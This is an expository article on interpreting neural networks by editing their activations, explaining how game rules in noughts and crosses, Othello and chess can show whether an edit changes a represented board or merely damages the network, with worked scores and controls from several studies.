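# Validity constraints as a test of whether an edit to a neural network's internal state is causal or destructive

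## What an internal edit is and how a rule of the domain can test it

An internal edit, or intervention, is a deliberate change to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, make such edits to find out what the activations represent. If changing certain activations makes a chess-playing network move as though a bishop had left the board, that is evidence that those activations represented the bishop's position. But an edit can also change the network's moves by breaking something in the network.

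Some domains have rules about which outputs are allowed in which situation, called validity constraints, and these can help tell the two cases apart. Chess permits only certain moves from a given position, English requires "the keys are" and forbids "the keys is", and an addition has one correct sum. A researcher can use such a rule to check whether the new output is right for the altered situation, which is much less likely to happen by accident than a mere change in output. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) say they work with chess partly because the true position is always known, so they can check that an edit is "correct, not merely plausible".

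### Activations, probes and two ways to edit

A small network that predicts moves in noughts and crosses can illustrate all the basic terms. It reads a game as a list of squares, numbered 1 to 9 row by row from the top left. It learned from random legal games, so it gives every legal move equal probability. After the input "5 1", X holds the centre, O holds the top left corner, and each of the seven empty squares gets a probability of one seventh.

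Activations last only as long as the computation on one input. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, contrast them with the weights, the permanent numbers that training produces. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token of the input (here, each move) has its own vector, or list of activations. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

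Suppose nine numbers in the toy network's residual stream record the board, one for each square: 1 for X, −1 for O, 0 for empty. Goldstein and Levinstein use the same simplification for a square in Othello. Real networks usually spread such a fact over many activations, and researchers most often find it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a fact from a network's activations. Here, the probe would learn from thousands of recorded vectors paired with the true boards. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to test for use, which is to alter what the probe reads, let the network finish its computation, and compare the predictions.

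The commonest edit adds a vector to the residual stream:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original vector, *v* is the direction of the edit and α is its strength. In the toy network, let *v* have −1 in the place for square 5, +1 in the place for square 9 and 0 everywhere else. With α = 1, the edit moves the X from the centre to the bottom right corner in the network's internal record, though the input is still "5 1". When an edit is meant to push behaviour towards or away from a trait such as politeness, *v* is called a steering vector. Strengths are hard to compare across networks because some have much longer residual-stream vectors than others. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore fixes the length of the added vector as a fraction of the length of *h*.

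In the narrow sense, activation patching takes its replacement values from a run on another input. For example, the researcher runs the network on "9 1", records some of its activations, and substitutes them for the corresponding activations during the run on "5 1". *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" for the same thing, but notes that other authors also use "activation patch" for deleting activations and even for steering.

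### Targeted and destructive edits

If an edit changes the network's probabilities for the next move, it had some effect, but it did not necessarily move the X. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more powerful edit may alter the intended fact more thoroughly but may also cause more "collateral damage", and then nobody can tell which of the two changed the behaviour. Repeating the experiment does not settle the question, because damage can be reproducible too. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that researchers can locate an internal structure, manipulate it and obtain stable effects without knowing what it represents.

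A targeted edit changes one represented fact and leaves the rest of the computation working as before. A destructive edit gets its effect from general disruption of the computation, and the intended fact has little to do with it. The definition of a targeted edit combines two requirements that Canby and colleagues measure separately. Completeness is the degree to which the edit has installed the new value. Selectivity is the degree to which it has spared everything else. They measure both with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit. For an edit that installs a new value, completeness is

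$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^{*})$$

where *P̂* holds the probabilities that the validation probe assigns after the edit, *P*\* puts all the probability on the intended value, and δ is a distance between 0 and 1. Selectivity works the same way for the other facts, with the probe's readings before the edit as the standard. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly selective, still scores zero.

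These methods measure only the internal state. A probe may decode "X in the corner" from activations that later layers do not use. It may also be inaccurate on a badly distorted vector, since it was trained on ordinary ones.

A state distorted in this way is called off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the states the network reaches on ordinary inputs. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that some edits produce activations that may be impossible to reach on any input, and that training never prepared the model to respond coherently to them. Even a small edit can produce an off-distribution state. If the researcher writes the X into square 9 but forgets to clear square 5, each of the nine numbers is still ordinary on its own, but the board has two Xs and one O with X to move, which no legal game produces.

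In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove geometrically that a patch combining two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin. A patch that combines the first coordinate of the state (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Researchers who edit activations generally assume that the resulting states are realistic for the network, but Grant and colleagues observe that they often don't test this assumption.

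An edit can push the internal state off-distribution without being destructive. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, and the vector *v* added to the state *h* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and that layer's output doesn't change, however far the edited state is from ordinary ones. That distance is a reason to suspect the edit is destructive, but determining whether it is requires checking what the network does next.

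### Scoring the output against two states

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the test for a network that plays Othello, and the same logic applies to any domain with rules. The test has four steps.

1. Choose an original state, the one that the real input implies, and a target state, the one that the edit should make the network represent.
2. List the outputs that the rules allow in each state.
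3. Apply the edit and leave the input alone.
4. Score the output against both lists.

The lists must exist before the edit. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the danger with an invented dialogue in which a researcher accepts an experiment as the intervention she had in mind only when the data match her prediction, so no result could count against her. Someone who edits activations can reason in the same circular way by counting every expected output as a success and every unexpected one as an edit that "didn't take". A rulebook prevents this because it determines the legal moves on the target board regardless of what the researcher hopes the edit will do.

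In the toy game, the original state has X on 5 and O on 1, and the target state has X on 9 and O on 1. Every possible output then falls into one of four groups.

- **Valid only for the target: square 5.** The centre is free only if the X has moved. This is the result that supports a targeted edit.
- **Valid only for the original: square 9.** The network is still working from the real input. The edit may have missed the relevant activations, or later layers may have restored the old fact from parts of the computation that the edit did not touch.
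- **Valid for both: squares 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8.** These moves are legal wherever the X stands, so they are uninformative.
- **Valid for neither: square 1.** The O holds this square on both boards. An output here is a sign of damage, either general disruption or a change to some fact that the edit should have left alone.

Davis and colleagues' score for chess, which they call legal move probability mass, adds up the probability that the network gives to all the outputs legal in a given state. The same sum works for each of the four groups. Here are the percentages for the unedited network, for a perfect targeted edit, and for an edit so destructive that the network spreads its probability evenly over all nine squares:

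| | Target only | Original only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| Targeted edit | 14 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| Destructive edit | 11 | 11 | 67 | 11 |

A researcher who checked only whether the output had changed would count both edits as successes, because that check does not distinguish outputs valid only for the target state from outputs valid for neither the original state nor the target. The researcher would also rank the destructive edit above the perfect one, because the destructive edit shifts 22 per cent of the probability to other squares and the perfect edit shifts 14 per cent.

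Scoring against the target alone is better, but only slightly in this position. The perfect edit scores 100 per cent, the destructive edit 78 and the untouched network 86. The scores are this close because the two boards share so many legal moves. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, deal with the overlap by scoring only cases where the two states require different outputs, and subtracting the rate of agreement with the original from the rate of agreement with the target. In the table, the corresponding difference is +14 for the perfect edit, −14 for no edit and 0 for the destructive edit.

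The choice of states matters as much as the formula. If the edit had erased the X instead of moving it, every move legal on the original board would also be legal on the target board, and an unedited network would score 100 per cent. Crowded positions are more useful. With only three squares empty, moving one piece leaves five squares illegal on both boards, and a network so scrambled that it spread its probability evenly over all nine squares would put 56 per cent on those five.

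Summing the probability of legal answers also has a flaw, because a network that always answered "4" would score perfectly here. Li and colleagues count both illegal moves among the top predictions and legal moves missing from them, which makes this kind of collapse easier to detect.

Even a favourable result could mean that the edit raised the probability of "5" directly, as an answer, without changing the represented board. Shih and colleagues distinguish these cases by varying what comes after the edit. In the toy game, we can keep the edit in place and extend the input to "5 1 3 2 6". If the network now represents X on 9, 3 and 6, the right-hand column is complete and the game is over, whereas with X on 5, 3 and 6 there is no line and play continues. An edit that only raised the probability of "5" would not make the network end the game at that point.

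### What each control rules out

The scores need a baseline, which the null edit provides. The researcher leaves the network unedited and scores its ordinary output against the target state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) does this with board positions. This tests whether the output already satisfied the target's rules because the original and target states overlap. The toy network's baseline is 86 per cent, so an edit that reached 88 would have achieved almost nothing.

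*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) includes runs that check the editing software by adding a zero vector or replacing activations with identical copies. If the output changes in such a run, the software is at fault.

A matched random direction is a randomly drawn vector, scaled to the same length as the edit under test and added in the same place. It tests whether any edit of that size would have had the same effect. If random vectors of equal length don't change the output, length alone cannot explain the effect. However, vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, therefore rescales random directions until they shift the model's output probabilities about as much as the direction under test.

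A random vector may be harmless only because the network barely responds to its direction, while the edit under test may run along a direction that the network uses heavily for something else. To check whether any meaningful content would have the same effect as the edit, a researcher can apply a placebo, which is a meaningful direction for a different concept, at the same length. In the toy game, a placebo could move the O from square 1 to square 3 and leave the X in the centre. The network should then assign no probability to square 5 and 14 per cent to square 1, which is illegal on both of the boards under test. If the placebo also raised the probability of square 5, the researcher could no longer credit the original edit with moving the X. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* sets a stricter test when two concepts compete. The direction for one must raise its outputs relative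 to the other's, the direction for the other must reverse the effect, and random directions must do neither.

None of these controls can replace the two lists. An edit can outperform every random vector and every placebo and still be destructive, if it disrupts a part of the computation that the network needs. Only the rules of the domain expose this, through outputs that are valid for neither state. The rules can also fail to detect an edit that reaches a valid output through a hidden pathway, one that ordinary inputs never activate.

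## Flipping a disc in a network that plays Othello

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more opposing discs lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the trapped discs. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

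The colour of one disc can therefore decide whether a move is legal, which makes a single disc a convenient thing to edit. Suppose a row reads black, white, empty, and Black is to move. Black may play on the empty square, because that traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the same move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped a white disc along another line.

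Li and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of squares in the order of play, with one token for each of the 60 squares except the four in the centre. It never receives the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising whole games cannot explain this, because a version trained without any games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02 per cent.

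A validity test needs a network that obeys the rules when unedited, and Othello-GPT does so slightly less reliably late in the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

### Editing one square by gradient descent

Li and colleagues first trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of the squares wrong at every layer. A small nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at layer 7, compared with 26.2 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

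To edit a square, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activations until its reading matched the target board:

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen starting layer, and take the activation vector at the latest move.
2. Let the probe read the board from this vector, and compute the loss, which measures how far its reading of the chosen square is from the target colour.
3. Move the vector a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat.
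4. Put the altered vector back, run the next layer, and do the same there, until the last layer.

Each small step has the form

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where *x* is the activation vector, *p* is the probe, *B'* is the target board, 𝓛 is the loss and α is the step size.

The edit has to be repeated at successive layers because it changes only the vector at the latest move. The vectors at earlier moves still carry information about the original board, and later layers read from them. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer turned the flipped disc back to its original colour, and the change held only after further edits.

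Starting the edits at layer 4, which meant editing five layers, gave the best results. An earlier start disturbs layers where the network has not yet formed a reliable representation of the board. A very late start changes the probe's reading but leaves too little computation afterward to change the predicted moves.

The failure of edits to only the last layers suggests that the full edit doesn't just write new moves into the output, even though it continues up to the final layer. If it did, editing only the last layers should work well. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) used a different method that edits one layer at a time. They also found that edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, even though their probes read the board almost perfectly there. The edits need later layers that can compute the legal moves.

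### Counting the errors

Li and colleagues tested the edit on 1,000 cases whose target boards they describe as reachable by legal play and 1,000 whose target boards are unreachable. In each case, they took the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the target board. They counted a move as a false positive if it was in the top *N* but illegal on the target board, and as a false negative if it was legal there but missing from the top *N*.

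The average error was 0.12 on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the null edit. The two lists have the same length, so every false positive comes with a missed legal move and the number of errors in each case is even. An average of 0.12 means that at least 94 per cent of the reachable cases had no errors.

The pairing also explains why the null edit produces more errors than one might expect. The legal moves before and after the flip differ by only 2.12 squares on average. But when a flip adds a single legal move, the unedited network usually makes two errors, because it misses the new move and predicts an illegal one in its place.

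Neither of these figures shows what a wrecked network would score, but that is easy to work out. Suppose 10 of the 60 tokens are legal and the edit has scrambled the ranking completely. The top 10 will then contain 10 × 10/60 ≈ 1.7 legal moves on average, which leaves 8.3 false positives and 8.3 false negatives, or about 16.7 errors. In general, the expected score is

$$2N\left(1 - \frac{N}{60}\right)$$

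With five legal moves, a fully scrambled network would make 9.2 errors on average. A network that no longer represented the disc colours but still avoided occupied squares would do only a little better. After 20 moves, 40 squares are empty, and guessing among them when 10 moves are legal gives an average of 15 errors. So a score near 0 indicates success, an edit with no effect would score about 2.7, and a severely damaging edit would score far higher.

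Mild damage is harder to recognise. An edit that flips the right disc but also disturbs a neighbouring one could make two or four errors, about as many as an edit that had no effect. The error count does not show whether the wrong moves were legal on the original board or on neither board.

The score also depends only on how the moves rank by probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still stay in the top *N*. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* when they switched off neurons that help make a particular square legal. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of that square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases, but top-*N* accuracy only fell from 99.995 to 99.8 per cent. To check for this problem, Li and colleagues also compared the full set of probabilities with an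 even spread over the target board's legal moves. The results showed a similar trend, so the low error counts probably do not hide large distortions.

### Boards that no game can reach

The unreachable boards are a hard test because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network cannot have learned the right answer from any game in its training data. The rules still determine which moves would be legal on such a board. If the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow which positions, an edit towards an unreachable board should disrupt its predictions.

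Li and colleagues may not have separated reachable boards from unreachable ones correctly. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) note that a flipped board in this setup need not be reachable, which they attribute to Li and colleagues' implementation. Brodjian and colleagues trained a new network and sorted 1,000 flips by exhaustive search: 441 led to reachable boards, 555 led to unreachable ones, and the search was inconclusive for the other four.

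Brodjian and colleagues also score the intended change separately from the rest of the output. Their edit index covers only squares whose legality the flip changes, and runs from −1 (the output matches the original board) to +1 (it matches the target). Their edit fidelity measures how much closer the edit brings the whole output to the correct one, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for a perfect match. A gradient edit like that of Li and colleagues had an index of +0.84 and a fidelity of 0.73 on reachable boards, and +0.82 and 0.71 on unreachable ones. Without an edit, the index was −0.93 on both kinds of board. The original finding therefore holds under a stricter division of the boards.

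One likely reason is that the network relies more on lines of squares than on whole positions. Singh and colleagues found that simple rules about the board describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well. In a typical rule, one square is empty, the next on the diagonal holds an opposing disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. Most lines on an impossible board are still possible, so success on such boards is less surprising if the network works line by line, though it is strong evidence against memorised positions.

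In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin made a much larger edit. He computed an entire activation vector from the board of a different game and overwrote the real one with it. He expected this to make the network incoherent. But when he did it after layer 4, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though it no longer gave the legal moves equal probability.

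### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues thought they needed the cumbersome gradient method because linear probes had failed. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A black disc is therefore "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so a linear probe for "black" fails. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were about 99 per cent accurate from the middle layers onward.

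This let them replace the repeated gradient steps with one vector addition at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the direction for "mine" on that square. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty".

| Edit | Errors with the null edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
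| Flip by vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase by vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Subtract "flipped" (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The result for erasing is remarkable because discs in Othello change colour but never leave the board. Erasing a disc may make its square a legal move again, although no game in the training data repeats a move. An average of 0.02 errors means that at least 99 per cent of cases had none. Researchers have since made a similar edit in chess, where pieces do leave the board.

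The last row in the table is for a direction Nanda and colleagues found that records whether the latest move turned a disc over. They picked a disc that had just changed colour and subtracted this direction, to see whether the network would then play as if the capture had not happened. Errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, or by 71 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for flipping by vector addition. The remaining errors may occur because the network also records the disc's new colour separately, and the subtraction leaves that record in place. They could also come from damage, and the error total does not distinguish the two explanations.

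### What a random edit would have added

Neither paper reports a random edit. Both use the null edit as a baseline, and Nanda and colleagues also compare their method with the gradient edit.

For the main results, this gap is not very serious. A random vector that had no effect would score about 2.7, and one that wrecked the network would usually score 10 or more. To score 0.1, a random vector would have to produce the legal moves of the altered board in nearly all of 1,000 cases with different positions and squares. The methods also do not use the legal moves to find the edit's direction, since the probes learn only from boards. Li and colleagues did choose the starting layer by its error on the test cases, but one choice of layer cannot encode 1,000 different answers.

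A random edit would be more useful for interpreting a middling score such as 0.486, because it would show how many errors come from the size of the edit alone. It would not expose an edit that changes the wrong disc as well as the right one. In Baldwin's example, flipping the corner disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also flipped B2, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the target board. Its output was correct for the board it now represented, in which both discs were flipped.

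Later studies have added other controls, but few include a random direction. Brodjian and colleagues replaced the network's activations with the average of the ten most similar states from training, and this never produced the right moves in Othello. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of Othello variants with different rules. Directions from a probe for one game could edit the board in the second game almost as well as the second game's own directions, but the only baseline for these edits was again the null edit.

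Another experiment, on changing which of two games the network follows, did include a closer control. The measure was standard Othello's share of the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Steering the components that track the game raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68 in one direction and lowered it to 0.01 in the other. Steering a comparable component in the same layer, along a direction learned for it in the same way, did not change the share.

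### How much of the network the board explains

Even a perfect edit would not prove that the network always uses its internal board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares may be legal late in the game, so the network could be using a simpler method that does not need every disc. Yet when they edited the internal board in the second half of games, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. They concluded that the network probably has several ways of finding legal moves. The edit shows that the internal board can determine the output, but other methods may contribute when nobody is editing the board.

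Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, have since taken a similar view. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), they accept that Othello-GPT combines its internal board with "a variety of brittle heuristics", and that this kind of board representation explains only part of the network's behaviour. Yuan and Søgaard are more confident in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout, with very similar features.

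That board may be incomplete, however. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a network trained first to predict moves and then to output the board. It often recovered only "enough of" the board to work out the next legal moves. The top-*N* score cannot detect this, because two boards with the same legal moves have the same correct answers.

Brodjian and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that edits can fail even when a probe can read the board. They trained the same kind of network on simpler versions of Othello. In one version, discs never change colour, and each square always ends up with the same colour of disc. A linear probe reads this board perfectly, even from a network with random weights, but every edit failed, with an index between −0.93 and −0.97. The network doesn't need to store a disc's colour separately, because the square determines it. In another version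 without flipping, the legal moves do depend on colour, and the linear probe scored 0.988 out of 1, but edits based on the probes still failed.

These failures do not all mean that the network lacks a usable board. In the second version, Brodjian and colleagues also trained a map that predicts the network's activations from a board, and used it to overwrite one layer's activations. When they trained this map on a single move number, its edits reached an index of +0.86, even though none of the target boards was reachable.

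## Removing a piece from a chess model's internal board

In chess, unlike Othello, ordinary games contain many positions with a piece missing. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) deleted pieces from the internal boards of two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers. He had trained both on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Each network predicts the next character in the usual written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and never receives the board or the rules. The 16-layer network's moves are legal 99.8 per cent of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

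Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, six for each side. The best probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 74.7 per cent for the same kind of probe on a 16-layer network with random weights.

### Deleting the piece about to move

The edit has four steps.

1. Find the network's most likely next move, for example a pawn from c2 to c3.
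2. Take that pawn off the real board. The result is the target board.
3. Subtract the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream at several layers, and leave the written record of the game alone.
4. Draw five moves from the edited network according to its probabilities, and check each one on both boards.

In the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen explains why he deletes the piece that is about to move. If he deleted a random piece, most legal moves would stay legal and the network probably would not have moved that piece anyway, so an unedited network would score almost as well as an edited one.

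He repeated the test in 5,000 positions. These are the percentages of legal moves for the 16-layer network:

| | Original board | Target board |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| Edit | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The null edit scores only 40.5 per cent on the target board because the network usually picks a move by the deleted piece. The edit raises this to 92.0 per cent. The fall from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent on the original board is partly a good sign, because some moves are legal only on the target board. One example is moving the queen from d3 to c2, the square the deleted pawn occupied. The 8-layer network gave similar results, rising from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent on the target board and falling from 99.8 to 81.8 per cent on the original.

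In one example, the edit removed the c2 pawn from the probe's readings but also made the readings of the other white pawns less distinct. The probe's directions for pawns on different squares may overlap, as the directions for two nearby squares did in Othello, so that subtracting one weakens the others. The legality score detects this only if the weakening causes the network to make an illegal move.

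### Adding up the legal probability

Davis and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games, and its recommended moves are legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Its tokens are squares, so the move e2e4 takes two of them. Instead of drawing sample moves, they add up the probability of every legal token. Let *y* hold the network's probabilities for the next token, and let *G* be the set of tokens that can form part of a legal move on board *B*. The legal move probability mass is

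$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

The score covers only one token at a time. Davis and Sukthankar (2024) describe an earlier chess network, using the same notation, that picks a move's starting square first and its destination in a second pass. When the next token is a starting square, the score therefore measures only whether the piece there has some legal move.

To compare different edits fairly, Davis and colleagues gave them all the same length. They changed the activation vector *x* by

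$$x' = x + \eta \, \frac{\lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert} \, u$$

Here *u* is the direction of the edit, and dividing it by its length gives every direction the same size. LayerNorm is the rescaling that a transformer applies to the residual stream before passing it to a layer. η is the strength of the edit, which was 0.5 in this comparison.

They compared the null edit with several others:

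- **Random.** The vector *u* is random.
- **Patch.** The vector *u* is the network's own activation vector from six tokens later in the same game. In contrast to ordinary activation patching, this adds the later state to the current one and does not replace anything.
- **Probe.** The vector *u* is the probe's direction for the piece that the network is about to move, with the sign reversed, as in Karvonen's edit.
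- **Sparse autoencoder.** The vector *u* has the same purpose as in the probe edit, but comes from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. In its basic form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

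where *f*(*x*) holds the features and *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalises feature activity. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for a single concept, such as one piece on one square. Davis and colleagues used a refined version with 12,288 features for a vector of 768 numbers, and about 14 features were active on average. They derived edits from it in two ways. One trained a probe on the features and translated its weights back into an activation vector. The other took the difference between the average features with and without a given piece on a given square.

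The table gives the average legal move probability mass. A dash means that they state no average.

| Edit | Original board | Target board | Board six tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.997 | 0.410 | – |
| Random | almost unchanged | – | – |
| Patch | 0.550 | – | 0.620 |
| Probe | – | 0.888 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | – | about 0.41 | – |

Random edits left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for probe edits of exactly the same length, so length alone cannot explain the probe edit's effect. Since random edits changed so little, they would probably score about 0.41 on the target board, like the null edit. A placebo, such as deleting a different piece with an edit of the same length, would be a harder test.

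Davis and colleagues conclude that the patch edit disrupts the network's ability to make legal moves on either board. The two averages are less conclusive. They add up to 1.17, so at least 0.17 of the probability was on tokens legal on both boards. If the overlap was exactly 0.17, every token with any probability was legal on at least one board, and the edit only blended two positions. If every token legal on the original board was also legal on the later one, 0.38 of the probability was on tokens legal on neither, which would be clear damage.

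### What a score of 41 per cent means

The study's abstract gives a success rate of 88 per cent for probe edits and 41 per cent for edits based on sparse autoencoders. The unedited network scores 41.0 per cent on the same target boards, so the sparse autoencoder edits did almost nothing. Their small improvement over no edit was statistically significant only because the sample contained about 400,000 edits. Without the baseline, a reader could take the 41 per cent to mean that these edits work about half as often as probe edits, or that they do serious damage.

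A badly damaged network would score much lower. At the start of a game, ten squares hold a piece that can move, so a network that spread its probability evenly over all 72 tokens would score about 14 per cent. An edit could reach 41 per cent by deleting some pieces properly and doing damage elsewhere, but that would be quite a coincidence. An average close to 0.997 on the original board would rule out that explanation.

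Davis and colleagues think the autoencoder's features don't correspond to chess concepts, because its training rewards compact reconstruction and uses no information about pieces or squares. Their probe results support this. Up to layer 7, probes on the features identified 77 to 81 per cent of squares correctly, about the same as the 78 per cent that a linear probe achieves on the network's unprocessed input. Edits based on these features therefore probably didn't target the pieces they were meant to delete.

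Sparse-autoencoder features can still influence a chess network. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a five-day project, Kutasov and Steinberg edited 30 features of Karvonen's 8-layer network that are active when the player to move is in check. Setting these features to 30 per cent of their maximum raised the score of the letter K, which begins a king move, even when the king was not in check. It also raised the scores of characters that cannot appear at that point in the notation. Those characters are invalid for any board position, so the edit changed more than the network's record of check. Kutasov and Steinberg suspect that some of the features also mark places in the notation.

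### How strong the edit should be

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, deleted pieces in the same way but varied the strength η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They did this for the first 25 moves of 500 games. For each move, only a narrow range of strengths worked well, and its centre was close to

$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

where *x* is the number of the move. The formula gives 0.56 for *x* = 1, 0.39 for *x* = 2 and 0.33 for *x* = 3, and then stays near 0.3. With a suitable strength, such as 0.3, edits succeeded 92 per cent of the time. The first move was an exception, because it needed a stronger edit and too much strength did little harm there.

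Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the best strength falls because each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the tokens before it. They also think the range narrows because the stream holds finer detail later in the game, which a strong edit can overwrite. They did not test either explanation.

The score drops on both sides of this range, for different reasons. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports that too weak an edit left the network making the same illegal moves as before, while too strong an edit made it output random characters. Also scoring the output against the original board would distinguish the two failures, because only the weak edit's moves are still legal there.

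Searching for the best strength can also inflate the result. Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move and found one that gave legal moves about 98 per cent of the time. He treats this as an upper bound, since the rules that score the edit also selected its strength. He also tried calculating the strength from the probe's reading:

$$s = \frac{A \cdot P - t}{V \cdot P}$$

Here *A* is the activation vector, *P* is the probe's vector for the piece, *V* is the vector to subtract and *t* is the target probe reading after the subtraction. The best value of *t* was about −10, which is a confident reading that the piece is gone. Aiming for the same probe reading in every position did 1 or 2 percentage points worse than using one fixed strength for all positions.

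### Which layers the edit has to reach

The best results came from editing several layers, but Karvonen also tested each layer of the 8-layer network separately. These are the percentages of moves that were legal on the target board, with the difference in percentage points from the null edit's 41.0 per cent:

| Edited layer | Legal moves | Difference from null edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
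| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

The edit at layer 8 had almost no effect, as its score was close to the null edit's. At layers 1 and 2, the score fell far below the null edit's 41 per cent, so those edits did more than fail to delete the piece. They probably damaged the computation, perhaps because an edit to a single layer has to be stronger. They could also have made the network even more likely to move the deleted piece. A score on the original board would distinguish the two explanations.

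In a preprint of their study, Davis and colleagues report a similar pattern for their 12-layer network. Edits had little effect before layer 2, worked best from layer 3 to layer 7, and became less successful after that. The probes decoded the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8. Their explanation, much the same as for Othello, is that the edit has to come after the network has computed the position and before it uses it.

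The average also hides some failures. Among edits to Black's pieces, the worst results were for queens on White's back row, especially on a1. Black pawns promote on that row, and the network has trouble predicting the rare promotion tokens.

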